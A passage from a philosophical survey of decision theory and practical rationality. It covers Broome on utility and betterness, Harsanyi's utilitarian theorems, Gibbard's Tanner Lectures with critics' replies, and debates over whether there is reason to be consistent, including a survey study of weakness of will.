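| Tuna | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The sandwich on the right | 1 | −19.2 |

Sarah should give him the tuna. She can still believe that the other sandwich is safe, but she shouldn't reason as if it were. With these utilities, she could ignore the possibility of peanuts only if it were less than about 0.5% likely.

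Nobody can consider every possibility in every decision. Belkoniene and Dziurosz-Serafinowicz take from Joyce the idea that a person who leaves some out is committed to the view that including them wouldn't change her preferences. Sarah can't be confident of this, although someone choosing between tuna and almond butter for a guest with no allergies could be.

So to judge whether to take something for granted, we need some idea of how likely it is to be false and how much that would matter. Practical reasons can justify the builder in budgeting for $110,000, but they aren't evidence that the project will cost that much. Similarly, Otto couldn't defend his credence of 0.99 in a rain of frogs by saying that it is wise to prepare for unlikely disasters. That might be a reason to buy a stronger umbrella, but it would apply equally to someone who thought a rain of frogs very unlikely.

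## Does a utility function measure goodness? Gibbard, Broome and Bratman in debate

Ana's policy of giving her family 0.6 of the weight yields a utility function, which records what she has settled on valuing. It does not measure how good each job would be. Broome thinks utility theory can also describe goodness. The axioms apply to any ranking of options, so we can read "A is preferred to B" in them as "A is better than B". A betterness ordering ranks options by how good they are, for one person or overall. If it satisfies the axioms, a utility function can represent it, just as one can represent preferences that satisfy them.

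Such a function can be right or wrong. Otto's utilities of 0 for an hour of agony on Tuesday and −1 for a twinge on Wednesday describe his preferences perfectly, but they misdescribe what is good for him if agony is as bad for him on Tuesdays as on other days. Parfit's supporters can state their objection this way, though they still have to defend their view of what is good for Otto and explain why he should prefer what is good for him.

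Completeness is hard to defend for betterness too. Neither the Fabergé egg nor the wedding album seems better, yet they don't seem equally good. Broome argues that "better" is vague in such cases. Other comparisons are similar, since two colours may not seem equally red even though neither seems redder. He offers several arguments that "better" is vague but says the general ones are not conclusive.

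### Two meanings of "utility"

In his 1991 paper "Utility", Broome complained that economists use the word both for a person's good and for a number that represents her preferences. He wanted them to keep only the second meaning. A person's good and her preferences can easily differ. If a mother would rather pay her daughter's fees than take a holiday, paying them has more utility by definition, but the holiday might be better for her.

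In *Lessons from economics*, Broome argues that the ambiguity also hides a doubtful assumption about risk. The assumption is that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her a greater expectation of good. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have assumed it in 1738. Suppose the goodness of your day is the number of hours you spend thinking about philosophy. The hypothesis then implies that one hour for certain is exactly as good for you as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome thinks the certain hour may well be better.

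Bernoulli showed that people can reasonably prefer $100 for certain to an even chance of $200 or nothing, because a second $100 may do them less good than the first. He did not consider that risk to the good itself might also be bad. Someone who thinks such risk is bad can still maximize expected utility, as long as each equal increase in her good adds less to her utility than the last.

Her choices don't determine which scale measures her good. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that we could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities with their squares and describe the same person as maximizing the expected square root of the new numbers. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities express how important various goals are to a person. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi, because nothing in its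 technical definition makes utility a measure of importance for ethics.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi used these utilities in an argument about how to combine the good of different people. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls his work a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory, because earlier utilitarians had taken for granted that we should add people's good together.

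Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 concerns a fixed group of people. Broome's version assumes that each person's betterness ordering and the overall betterness ordering satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and that if one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall. It follows that overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

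An example with two people, Ida and Jay, shows why. Suppose overall utility is 0 when both have a utility of 0. An outcome that gives Ida 10 and Jay 0 has an overall utility of 10, and so does one that gives Jay 10 and Ida 0.

A fair coin toss between those last two outcomes has an overall utility of 10, the average of 10 and 10, and gives Ida and Jay an expected utility of 5 each. An outcome that gives each of them 5 for certain is just as good for both of them as the toss, so it must be just as good overall. Its overall utility is therefore also 10.

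Another coin toss gives both of them 10 or both of them 0. Each again expects 5, so this toss also has an overall utility of 10. Since one outcome is worth 0, the other must be worth 20. In each case, overall utility is the sum of Ida's and Jay's utilities.

If the outcome that favours Jay had an overall utility of 20 instead of 10, the same reasoning would make his utility count twice as much as hers. To get equal weights, we also have to assume that morality is impartial and that we can compare one person's utility with another's.

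People who would rather toss a coin for the kidney in Diamond's case will object to the first coin toss, because they think a toss can be worth more than the average of its outcomes. A defender of the theorem can answer that the patients' utilities should include the good of being treated fairly.

### Whose probabilities?

A betterness ordering of prospects needs probabilities. If we used each person's own credences, it would be good for Otto, who is confident that it will rain frogs tomorrow, to pay 0.90 for a ticket worth 1 if it does. It seems more accurate to say that the ticket looks good to him. If we used the facts, every losing ticket would be worthless even before the outcome is known, and the ordering would not help someone who has to choose then. The most natural choice is the probabilities that the available evidence supports.

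The theorem also requires everyone's ordering to use the same probabilities. Suppose Otto's ordering uses his credence of 0.99 in frogs, and Ruth's uses her credence of 0.001. They make a bet that raises the winner's utility by 1 and lowers the loser's by 1.

| | If it rains frogs | If it doesn't | Expected gain on own credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | +1 | −1 | 0.98 |
| Ruth | −1 | +1 | 0.998 |
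| Total change | 0 | 0 | |

The bet is better for both of them by their own orderings, so it ought to be better overall. But the bet leaves the total utility unchanged whatever the weather, so if we add up utilities, it is exactly as good as no bet. Unequal weights don't solve the problem, because if Otto's utility counted double, we could halve his stake and the total would again be unchanged.

### A hundred and nothing, or forty-nine each

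Even with shared probabilities, the theorem implies that we should add up utilities, which may not be the same as adding up good. For example, if we can measure each person's good and utility is its square root, the two sums can rank outcomes differently.

| Shares of good | Total good | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 49 and 49 | 98 | 7 + 7 = 14 |

A utilitarian who wants the greatest total of good must choose the unequal shares, but the theorem favours the equal ones. Greaves (2017) explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made this objection. They argued that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, but had not connected those utilities with well-being.

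The square root affects risks to one person in the same way. A coin toss that gives Ida either 100 units of good or none has an expected utility of 5, so it is as good for her as 25 units for certain. Likewise, giving Ida 100 units and Jay none is as good as giving them 25 each. In *General and Personal Good*, Broome uses the theorem to connect the value of avoiding risk with the value of avoiding inequality. If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, then utility increases linearly with good, neither risk nor inequality is bad in itself, and the theorem supports utilitarianism.

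Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Parfit made it well known among philosophers in a 1991 lecture, though Broome notes that it was already economists' standard account of the value of equality. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's units thinks that raising Jay from 0 to 49 adds 7 to overall value, whether Ida has 49 units or 1,000. Other egalitarians think the value of raising Jay depends on how he compares with Ida.

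The objection to Harsanyi assumes we can measure good before deciding how much it counts. Broome suggests in *Weighing Goods* that we can't. As the philosopher Jake Nebel explains, Broome thinks the theorem's conclusion itself provides the basis for comparing different people's good. When we move from the unequal shares to the equal ones, Ida loses 51 units and Jay gains 49. If we judge that Jay's gain counts for more than Ida's loss, then on Broome's suggestion we have also judged that it is larger, so the units were wrong. Broome has since expressed doubt that prioritarianism is intelligible.

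This defence of Bernoulli's hypothesis makes utilitarianism a weaker claim. Someone who always favours the worse off could call herself a utilitarian by saying that the worse off always gain more. We also seem to have some independent idea of how large a benefit is. If two patients are in equal pain, and we could relieve one for an hour or the other for two, we can say who would gain more without first deciding whom to treat.

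### Gibbard's Tanner Lectures

Gibbard discussed Harsanyi's work in three Tanner Lectures at Berkeley in 2006. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2007), he argues that consistent planning pushes us towards a broadly utilitarian ethics. The book version, *Reconciling our aims* (2008), includes comments by Bratman, Broome and the philosopher Frances Kamm, along with Gibbard's reply.

The lectures treat moral questions as questions about how to live with other people and how to feel about what they do. To think an act wrong is, roughly, to think it warrants resentment from others and guilt in the person who did it. Gibbard compares this judgment to a plan to have those feelings. We can't choose what to feel, but if you take a piece of cake I wanted, my resentment may fade once I realize you had as much right to it as I did.

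Bratman's comment is called "Normative Thinking and Planning, Individual and Shared". His own theory gives us a reason to distinguish normative thinking from planning. When Ana adopts a policy of giving her family 0.6 of the weight, she plans to stay in her present job, but she doesn't think running the ward would be wrong.

In his lectures, Gibbard allows for some cases of this kind by treating only the forming of preferences as normative, and not picking between options tied for first place. Some philosophers object that he must then explain what it is for an act to be "okay", and that being okay may be a property we discover rather than something we plan. He answers that to believe an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it.

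This works for ties, but not for Ana. Since adopting her policy, she has preferred to stay, but she still thinks it would be okay to run the ward. On Gibbard's definition, she would have to rule out the preference she now has. He later suggests that we permit an option by leaving it on the list from which we pick. This fits her case better, because she can leave running the ward on the list and still prefer to stay.

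### Six chambers

Gibbard's argument requires people's plans to satisfy the axioms, and he accepts that the axioms conflict with some strong intuitions. He defends them with a case from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. In it, you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but you can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people would pay more if it were the only bullet than if it were one of four.

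Gibbard argues that they have this backwards. Facing four bullets gives you the same chances as playing two rounds. In the first, you face three bullets and can't pay. If you survive, you face two bullets and can pay to remove both.

| | Chance of surviving if you don't pay | Chance of surviving if you pay |
|---|---|---|
| Four bullets, pay to remove one | 2/6 = 1/3 | 3/6 = 1/2 |
| Two rounds, pay to remove both bullets in the second | 1/2 × 4/6 = 1/3 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |

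If you die in the first round, the money is no use to you anyway. So you should pay as much to remove one bullet of four as to remove both bullets when there are only two, and that is surely more than you would pay to remove the only bullet. To keep the original intuition, you would have to reject a step in this argument, and Gibbard thinks each step is harder to give up than the intuition. He concedes that experts disagree.

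### Would you have agreed?

The lectures also use a case from the philosophers Diane Jeske and Richard Fumerton. Two canoes capsize, and a man on the bank can save either two children he doesn't know, who are nearby, or his own daughter, who is farther away. Many people think he is allowed to save his daughter, but utilitarianism seems to require him to save the other two.

Gibbard imagines two fathers who agree on a rule in advance. One will be on the bank, with one of his children in the far canoe. The other will be absent, with both his children in the near canoe. Each father is equally likely to be in either position.

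| Rule | Children the father on the bank loses | Children the absent father loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save your own child first | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Save as many children as you can | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both fathers would do better to agree to save as many children as possible. If one of them later objected to the rule, the other could reply that the objector would have agreed to it before he knew where he would be. Gibbard thinks this answer has moral force. He takes from Scanlon the ideal of living with others on a basis that nobody could reasonably reject, and suggests that it is unreasonable to reject a rule you would have chosen for your own good if you hadn't known who you would be.

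Another of Harsanyi's theorems, from 1953, generalizes the example. If your preferences satisfy the axioms and you think you are equally likely to be anyone in a fixed population, you will prefer the rules that produce the greatest total utility. In this theorem, Ida's utility represents your preferences about how things go if you turn out to be her.

A father might still break the agreement when he saw his own child drowning. If each father expected the other to break it, neither would have much reason to keep it. Gibbard sets this problem aside by assuming that everyone will keep whatever they agree to. He accepts that a more realistic agreement might let parents save their own children.

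Critics of utilitarianism often say it ignores the separateness of persons because it lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Gibbard replies with an example in which Ida and Jay could live under either of two social arrangements.

| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Ida | 9 | 5 |
| Jay | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |

Jay can complain that A sacrifices him for Ida's benefit, and Ida can likewise complain that B sacrifices her for Jay's. Who counts as being sacrificed depends on which arrangement we start from, and we can't determine the starting point from the fact that Jay and Ida are separate people.

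The harder problem is how to assign the numbers. Suppose that 4 of Ida's 9 units under A come from having a big funeral, which matters a great deal to her. Jay imagines being Ida but can't see why she should care about something that happens after her death, so he values her life at 5 under either arrangement. If he might turn out to be either person, his average value is 3 for A and 4 for B, so he would not have agreed to A. Ida would not have agreed to B.

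Gibbard concludes that we can't read a person's good from anyone's preferences. We have to decide what should count as someone's good for the purpose of living together, and he cites Broome as holding a similar view. For Gibbard, to believe that the funeral is part of Ida's good is to plan to give it a certain role in how we treat each other. He admits that he can't say which such beliefs to hold.

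Broome's question about utility therefore also matters to Gibbard. If we choose a measure of good by asking how to live with others, we will have made many of our moral choices before we add up people's good.

In *Reconciling Our Aims*, a review that shares the book's title, Lenman objects that some goods are hard to treat this way. Suppose one outcome gives you an enormous amount of fun and me none, while another gives us both a fair amount. If the first has the higher total, the utilitarian has to prefer it. She can favour equal shares of money by saying that an extra dollar does a rich person less good than a poor one. It is harder to say this about fun, because for a classical utilitarian fun is utility.

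Kamm defends intuitions that count against utilitarianism. Lenman reports Gibbard's view that many of our intuitions about killing reflect squeamishness about doing it up close, and do not survive careful thought. Gibbard also thinks appeals to respect for persons beg the question, because we must know what morality requires before we can say what respect involves. Squeamishness could explain some intuitions about killing, but it does not seem to apply to Lenman's case, where nobody is killed and the issue is only how to share something good.

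### One scale for everyone

In his third lecture, Gibbard tries not to rely on any idea of a person's good. He considers each person's goal-scale, the utility function that would guide her actions once she accepted the moral rules of her society. It might put great weight on not killing people, for example, even when killing would help her. He argues that it would be self-defeating for those rules to allow people to have different goal-scales.

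Lenman tests the argument on two rivals from the story of the Trojan War, Troilus and Diomedes, who both want to win Cressida. Each may court her but must not kill his rival or abduct her. A demon then gives each man a pair of buttons and a table of their chances of success. The table might look like this, with the 1/4 chances chosen here for illustration.

| | Diomedes presses A | Diomedes presses B |
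|---|---|---|
| Troilus presses X | Troilus 1/4, Diomedes 1/4 | Troilus 1/2, Diomedes 0 |
| Troilus presses Y | Troilus 0, Diomedes 1/2 | Troilus 1/3, Diomedes 1/3 |

Troilus has a better chance if he presses X, whatever Diomedes does, and Diomedes has a better chance if he presses A, whatever Troilus does. So they end up with a 1/4 chance each, although they could have had 1/3 each by pressing Y and B. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gibbard argues that rules leading to such results are wasteful, so anyone could reasonably reject them, and that people should adopt a common goal-scale instead.

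He supports this with a geometrical result. Let x be an arrangement's value on Ida's goal-scale and y its value on Jay's, and suppose they can achieve any pair of positive values for which x² + y² is no more than 100. These pairs fill a quarter of a circle. An arrangement that wastes nothing must lie on the curved edge, since from anywhere inside both people could do better.

At the point where x is 6 and y is 8, the straight line 6x + 8y = 100 touches the edge, and every other available pair gives a total below 100. This arrangement is therefore the best one on a common scale that multiplies Ida's values by 6 and Jay's by 8. The same method works for any point on the edge.

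Lenman reports that Broome called this the "tangent theorem" and took a rather negative view of its ethical significance. One possible reason for doubt is that every point on the edge is best on some scale. The point (8, 6) is best on the scale 8x + 6y, and (10, 0), which gives Jay nothing, is best on a scale that counts only Ida's values. So the theorem gives us no reason to choose one point over another, and we have to choose a point before we can work out the weights.

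Gibbard recognizes a related limit, which is that he considers only one fixed set of possible arrangements. If Ida and Jay's circumstances changed, the best arrangement for them might correspond to different weights. Some contract theorists would let the weights depend on bargaining power. Gibbard suggests that people could reasonably reject a society run on that basis, but this is a moral claim that doesn't follow from the theorem.

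He also assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities, and notes that a result of Broome's is discouraging for cases where they don't. Ruth and Otto, for example, would both agree to the bet on frogs, but if we add up their utilities using a single set of probabilities, betting is no better than not betting.

Even a common goal doesn't guarantee that people will act together well. Gibbard imagines a giant boulder about to roll down a hill onto a village of utilitarians. Each villager rescues as many children and possessions as possible, which is the best any of them can do given what the others are doing. Together, though, they could have pushed the boulder harmlessly down the other side of the hill. Gibbard therefore relies on agreements as well as a common goal. He had proved that, under certain conditions, utilitarians have reason to keep an ideal agreement if they all know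 it will be kept, even if it isn't binding.

Lenman doubts that the mere possibility of a demon with buttons shows that Troilus and Diomedes should give up their rivalry. They could agree to press Y and B and remain rivals in everything else. Gibbard's theorem implies that this agreement is best on some common scale, but neither man has to care whether the other succeeds, so the scale would describe what they do together and not what either wants.

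Bratman's work on shared activity helps explain this kind of arrangement. Two people with different ultimate aims can still share a plan. One may want to sell a house and the other to live in it, yet both can intend to paint it together and fit their plans to each other's. Gibbard could reply that the dilemma remains, because as long as Troilus and Diomedes keep their separate aims, each has a reason to press the other button.

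## Is there any reason to be consistent?

Gibbard and Harsanyi both argue from the premise that people's preferences satisfy the axioms of decision theory. Someone whose preferences violate these axioms can ask why she should change. Consistent plans are useful, but that gives her no reason to change when inconsistency would do no harm, and most of us will never face the dean's money pump. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny doubt that she has any reason to be consistent. They think a person's other reasons already settle what she should believe and intend, so consistency as such adds no further reason.

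### Reasons that do not depend on ends

A man can't give himself a reason to buy poison just by making it his goal to kill someone. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, concludes that our reasons for taking means come from the value of the ends, whether or not we have adopted those ends. His example is Annabel, who has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, so she also has a reason to buy food, even though feeding the child is not one of her ends.

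Raz thinks that when a decision seems to create a reason, what people do afterwards can often explain why. Suppose you could see either of two equally good films tonight, and you decide on the first. If the decision itself doesn't strengthen the case for the first film, you still have just as much reason to see the second. Once you buy a ticket, though, you have a better reason to see the film it's for. If the ticket turned out to be for the second film, you would have a reason to change your mind.

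Raz agrees that something has gone wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows she can't buy it without making an offer, and says she has no intention of ever making one. This is true whether or not the car is worth buying. In his view, her capacity to respond to what she sees as reasons has malfunctioned, much as it does in people who dither or constantly change their minds.

Raz thinks the same fault can occur with ends as well as means. He imagines a teacher who believes she ought to care how well she teaches but doesn't care. She shows weakness by failing to adopt an end. If she does care, and believes that commenting on essays is essential to good teaching, but still writes no comments, she shows weakness by failing to take the means.

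Kolodny's doubts extend to beliefs. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he calls the idea that we are required to make our beliefs and intentions formally coherent for its own sake the "Myth of Formal Coherence". When Ruth wonders whether it will rain, she looks at the forecast. She doesn't ask whether believing it will rain would fit her other beliefs. If the forecast gives her good reason to expect rain, it is hard to see what a further reason to be consistent would add.

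The same seems true of her plans. Suppose Ruth intends to visit Edinburgh, believes she must buy a ticket tonight, and doesn't intend to buy one. She should buy the ticket if she has conclusive reason to go, and drop the plan if she has conclusive reason not to. Either way, she can work out what to do by thinking about the trip.

Kolodny still has to explain why inconsistency looks like a failure to do what we have reason to do. He suggests that when rationality requires something of a person, she believes she has conclusive reason for it, so the requirement seems to her to have authority. But we also criticize other people as irrational when we don't share their beliefs about their reasons. And as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can hold inconsistent beliefs without having any view about what she has reason to believe. Bridges argues in *Kolodny on the normativity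 of rationality* that Kolodny's explanation fails and that rationality has real authority of its own.

### What consistency requires of a poisoner

We can't decide whether people have reason to meet a requirement of consistency until we know what it requires. Suppose a man intends to kill his neighbour and believes that he must buy poison to do it, but doesn't intend to buy any. Philosophers disagree about how to state the requirement he violates.

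- **Narrow scope:** if he intends the murder and believes that he must buy poison to commit it, then rationality requires him to intend to buy poison.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires him not to combine intending the murder and believing that he must buy poison with not intending to buy it.

Suppose a man intends to commit murder and believes that he needs to buy poison to do it. On the narrow version, rationality requires him to intend to buy it. If we add that people have reason to do what rationality requires, he has a reason to intend to buy poison, and he created that reason by deciding to commit murder. This is the bootstrapping that Bratman wanted to avoid when he denied that a policy is a further reason.

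On the wide version, the poisoner can comply by giving up the murder or by changing his mind about needing poison, so we can't infer that rationality requires him to intend to buy poison. Broome and Bratman both favour this version, partly because it seems to avoid bootstrapping.

Raz argues that if the poisoner has a reason not to combine these attitudes, he has a reason to buy the poison, because buying it is one way to act on that reason. He has an equally strong reason to give up the murder, and he should do that instead because killing is wrong. The problem therefore remains, since we wanted to say that his evil plan gave him no reason at all to buy poison.

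The argument assumes that a person has some reason to do anything that would be a way of acting on a reason she has. This assumption can lead to absurd results. If you have a reason to post a letter, you might seem to have a reason to post it or burn it. Burning it would be one way of acting on this second reason, so you would have a reason to burn a letter you ought to post. Raz avoids this result by denying that a reason to post the letter is also a reason to post it or burn it. Others, including Broome, deny that the initial assumption always holds.

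The philosopher Kieran Setiya raised a version of the problem that relies on a weaker assumption. In his version, the poisoner is so obsessed that he can't give up his intention or his belief, and he can become consistent only by intending to buy the poison. The claim that a reason carries over to the only available means is more plausible than the claim that it carries over to every possible means, but Broome denies both.

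### Broome's requirements

In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome distinguishes the question of what rationality requires from the question of what we have reason to do. Similarly, a member of a club that requires ties can ask whether he has any reason to wear one, even if he knows the rule. Broome has no general method for discovering the requirements of rationality. He defends them one at a time, largely by appealing to intuitions about cases.

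One of them is the instrumental requirement, which Núñez sets out in full. Rationality requires that you intend a means if all of the following are true:

1. You intend some end.
2. You believe that without the means, the end would not come about.
3. You believe that the means will not come about unless you intend it.

The third condition deals with cases like the donkey that wakes you at six. Limiting the requirement to your own actions might seem enough, because waking up is something that happens to you.

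Broome uses a case from Frances Kamm to show that you can intend an end, and believe that some act of yours is necessary for it, without having to intend that act. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain and believes that the necessary dose of morphine will kill her as a side effect. He also intends to admit a new patient. The hospital has no spare beds and he can't move living patients out, so he believes he can admit the new patient only by killing an existing one. He doesn't have to intend the killing, because he believes that he will kill a patient anyway. We may object to his conduct, but his intentions are consistent.

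Another requirement, which Broome calls enkratic, is to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to wipe out humanity but doesn't intend to. On Broome's wide-scope version, she can comply by dropping the belief.

This seems right for Ava, but it also seems too permissive. Suppose a man believes he ought to phone his doctor but doesn't intend to. He could become consistent by persuading himself that he needn't phone, just because he doesn't intend to. Defenders of the narrow version take cases like this to show that the belief should control the intention. Broome handles them with a separate rule about what people may base their attitudes on. The rule allows the man to form the intention because he believes he ought to phone, but forbids him to give up the belief because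 he lacks the intention.

Broome leaves open whether we have any reason to satisfy these requirements. Daoust reports that Broome is convinced they have normative force but can't find a satisfactory argument for it. Some philosophers respond that we shouldn't expect one. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that we can't justify morality by appealing to something else and don't need to, and they think the same is true of consistency. Kolodny replies that it would be a kind of fetishism to pursue consistency for its own sake. The comparison with morality also seems weak, because it is much easier to doubt that there is anything wrong with a harmless inconsistency than to doubt that cruelty is wrong.

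### Having a position of one's own

Bratman calls people who share these doubts "myth theorists". In "Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance" (2009) and the essays in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), he tries to give a reason to be consistent. A person's plans are a large part of the standpoint from which she governs herself. If her plans conflict, or omit means she believes she must intend in order to achieve her ends, she has no settled standpoint from which to govern herself on that matter. Since we have reason to govern ourselves, we have reason to avoid such inconsistencies.

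Ruth, for example, intends to go to Edinburgh but doesn't intend to buy the ticket she believes she needs. If her friend asked whether she was really coming, neither yes nor no would be quite accurate. She could settle the matter by buying the ticket or cancelling the visit. She loses self-governance in this particular case, so Bratman no longer has to rely only on the general usefulness of good habits.

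Some philosophers explain why our plans should be consistent by appealing to consistency in our beliefs. If intending to go to Edinburgh involves believing that you will go, then Ruth, who intends to go and believes that she won't go without a ticket, is committed to believing that she will get one. But Bratman's cyclist intended to stop at the bookshop without believing that he would. And even if this account worked for plans, it would not explain why our beliefs should be consistent.

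Bratman also answers the case of the obsessed poisoner. He suggests that the reason to be consistent does not apply when someone is psychologically unable to change the attitude in question. The man can't govern himself in this respect, so consistency gives him no reason to buy poison.

Bratman's reply seems to exempt too many people. Suppose a devoted father could not stop intending to keep his daughter alive. He believes that she will die unless he gives her medicine, but he doesn't intend to give it to her. He has a very strong reason to give it, because her life matters. But he also seems just as inconsistent as Ruth, and the reply implies that he has no reason of self-governance to resolve the inconsistency.

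Another difficulty is that some people may not care about governing themselves. Suppose Leo likes to act on impulse, and his life goes well because his sister looks after his affairs. He intends to spend August in Greece and knows he must renew his passport, but he doesn't intend to renew it. If we have reason to govern ourselves only when we value doing so, Leo has no such reason. Bratman's argument then doesn't apply to him, although his attitudes clash just as Ruth's do.

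If Leo has a reason to govern himself whether or not he cares about doing so, Bratman has to defend a claim about what is worth having. A Humean would reject that claim, just as he denies that Otto has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesdays. Most people do want some control over their lives, so Bratman's argument may give most of us a reason to keep our plans consistent, but it doesn't show that everyone who makes plans has one.

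### Endorsing consistency

Gibbard would start with what we mean by saying that Leo has a reason to be consistent. On his view, to call consistency rational is to endorse norms that require it. To call something a reason for Leo is, roughly, to plan to count it in favour of an act or attitude if one is in Leo's position. People can endorse consistency for Leo's case even if he doesn't value self-governance.

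But Leo may not endorse it, and he can ask why he should. Gibbard can point out that attitudes have functions, and that some combinations of attitudes can't all fulfil theirs. If Ana can only rest or go to work and has ruled out both, nothing she does will accord with her views. If Ruth is right that she needs to intend to buy a ticket, she can't carry out her plan to visit Edinburgh while she lacks that intention.

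Leo would also have trouble rejecting consistency altogether. To reject a norm is to rule out accepting it. If he is willing to both reject and accept the norm, he hasn't taken a position that anyone could disagree with. So he needs some consistency just to have a view about whether to be consistent. This argument supports only a very modest requirement, since he could reject the independence axiom, for example, and still state his view without difficulty.

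Credences are harder to fit into this account. A credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.41 in no rain to succeed together. Gibbard's ticket machine suggests an answer. Someone who bought tickets using credences of 0.595 and 0.405 instead would do better whatever the weather. But she would gain only 0.000025 more on average, so if this is her reason to be consistent, it is a very weak one.

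### Starting from reasons

Benjamin Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), and Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), avoid the problem by explaining rationality as responding correctly to the reasons available to you. On their view, Broome's Lois isn't irrational to eat the contaminated fish, because she has no way of knowing about the salmonella. If they're right, we don't need a further reason to be rational, because asking for one would be like asking what reason we have to do what we have reason to do.

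We can explain what is wrong with many inconsistencies without treating consistency as a separate requirement. Someone who believes both that the shop is open and that it isn't must have at least one belief that her evidence doesn't adequately support, whatever her evidence is. We can tell that she has made a mistake without knowing which belief lacks support.

The explanation is less convincing when our reasons leave us a choice. Suppose you may go to the supermarket today but don't have to, and you have good evidence that you can get there only by bicycle. Your reasons permit you to intend to go, and they support your belief about the bicycle. They also permit you not to intend to get on the bicycle, since you needn't go at all. Each of these is acceptable by itself, but having all of them together seems irrational.

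Lord suggests that forming an intention can change your reasons. Once you intend to go to the supermarket, you may have to intend to get on the bicycle, although you didn't have to before. This brings back a limited form of bootstrapping, but it need not help the poisoner, because his reasons never permitted him to intend murder.

Kiesewetter instead argues that if you keep an intention you won't carry out, you are likely to waste time and effort on it. Ruth, for example, might turn down dinner with her neighbour because of a trip she will never take. This explains most ordinary cases, but some idle intentions waste nothing. Leo's plan for August might never affect anything else he does. Kiesewetter would then have to find some other drawback to Leo's intention or accept that Leo isn't irrational.

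Credences raise the same problem if evidence can leave us a choice. Suppose your evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in rain, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in no rain. If you choose 0.61 for rain and 0.40 for no rain, your evidence permits each credence, but they add up to 1.01. One response is that evidence never permits more than one precise credence in a proposition. Another is that in such cases it supports a range rather than an exact number.

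### Pastries and a job application

Philosophers usually test these theories against their own intuitions, but Messerli, Fink and Reuter (2022), in *The varying rationality of weakness of the will*, surveyed 522 people recruited online. They asked each participant to imagine one of two situations. In one, a colleague brings your favourite pastries to work a few days after you have started a diet on your doctor's advice. In the other, one of your favourite films comes on when you are about to write a letter for a job application.

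Participants rated how valuable each option was, all things considered, from 0 to 10. They then said what they would do and rated how rational their choice was, from −3 to 3. The researchers excluded 17 people who were not native English speakers, which left 505. Of the 384 who chose the diet or the letter, only 19 had rated the other option higher. Of the 121 who chose the pastry or the film, 54 had rated the diet or the letter higher, so nearly half chose against their own valuation.

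In the first study, people who chose the film might still have been able to write the letter the next day. Messerli and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 302 people, in which the application was due at midnight. The average ratings followed the same order as before.

| Choice | How it compares with the person's own valuation | Average rationality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the letter | Matches | +2.43 |
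| Writes the letter | Conflicts | +0.50 |
| Watches the film | Matches | −0.50 |
| Watches the film | Conflicts | −1.71 |

People rated themselves as more rational when their choice matched their valuation, but what they chose mattered more. Those who wrote the letter despite valuing the film more rated themselves as more rational than those who valued the film more and watched it. In the first study, by the researchers' measure, the choice itself accounted for about 38% of the variation in the ratings, and whether it conflicted with the person's valuation accounted for about 9%.

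Messerli and colleagues explain the order by proposing three requirements. You should not value any alternative above what you intend, you should intend what you judge you ought to do, and you should not value any alternative above what you judge you ought to do. If participants judged that they ought to write the letter, the four groups in the table violate none, one, two and three of these requirements respectively.

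The researchers assumed that participants made this judgment. But some of those who valued the film more and watched it may have thought they were free to skip the application. If so, they violated none of the three requirements. They may have rated themselves low because they took "rational" to mean something like "sensible", and thought it more sensible to apply for a good job. The results would then fit an account based on reasons quite well.

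Messerli and colleagues argue that such an account can't support all their requirements. Suppose you ought to choose one of two options, and your reasons permit you to value either above the other. They argue that the account would then forbid you to intend either. The difficulty is much the same as in the supermarket case, where reasons permit each attitude but not the combination, so Kiesewetter and Lord could try similar replies. Messerli and colleagues prefer Fink's earlier account, on which attitudes are irrational when they can't all succeed.

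They also use the second study against Alex Worsnip, who holds that attitudes are incoherent when anyone who has them would be disposed to give up at least one on becoming fully aware of them all. Of the 46 people who chose the film, 28 had rated the letter as more valuable. The researchers then asked these 28 whether they wanted to change their decision or their ratings. Only 3 wanted to change their decision, and the other 25 stood by their answers. Worsnip could reply that an imaginary choice gives people little motive to revise anything, or that someone can think a letter more valuable than a film without thinking that she should write it tonight.

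Messerli and colleagues defend their use of ordinary judgments by pointing out that "rational" is about as common in American English as "delicious", so people who aren't philosophers should know how to use it. Their results suggest that, unlike Broome, people don't use the word only for consistency. But the way people use a word doesn't show whether they have any reason to be consistent. The people who chose the film against their own valuation rated their own rationality at −1.71 on average, and nearly all stood by the choice. Raz and Kolodny could say that if these people had a reason to turn off the television, it was the job, not the mismatch between their ratings and their choice.

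## What could favour one consistent set of credences over another?

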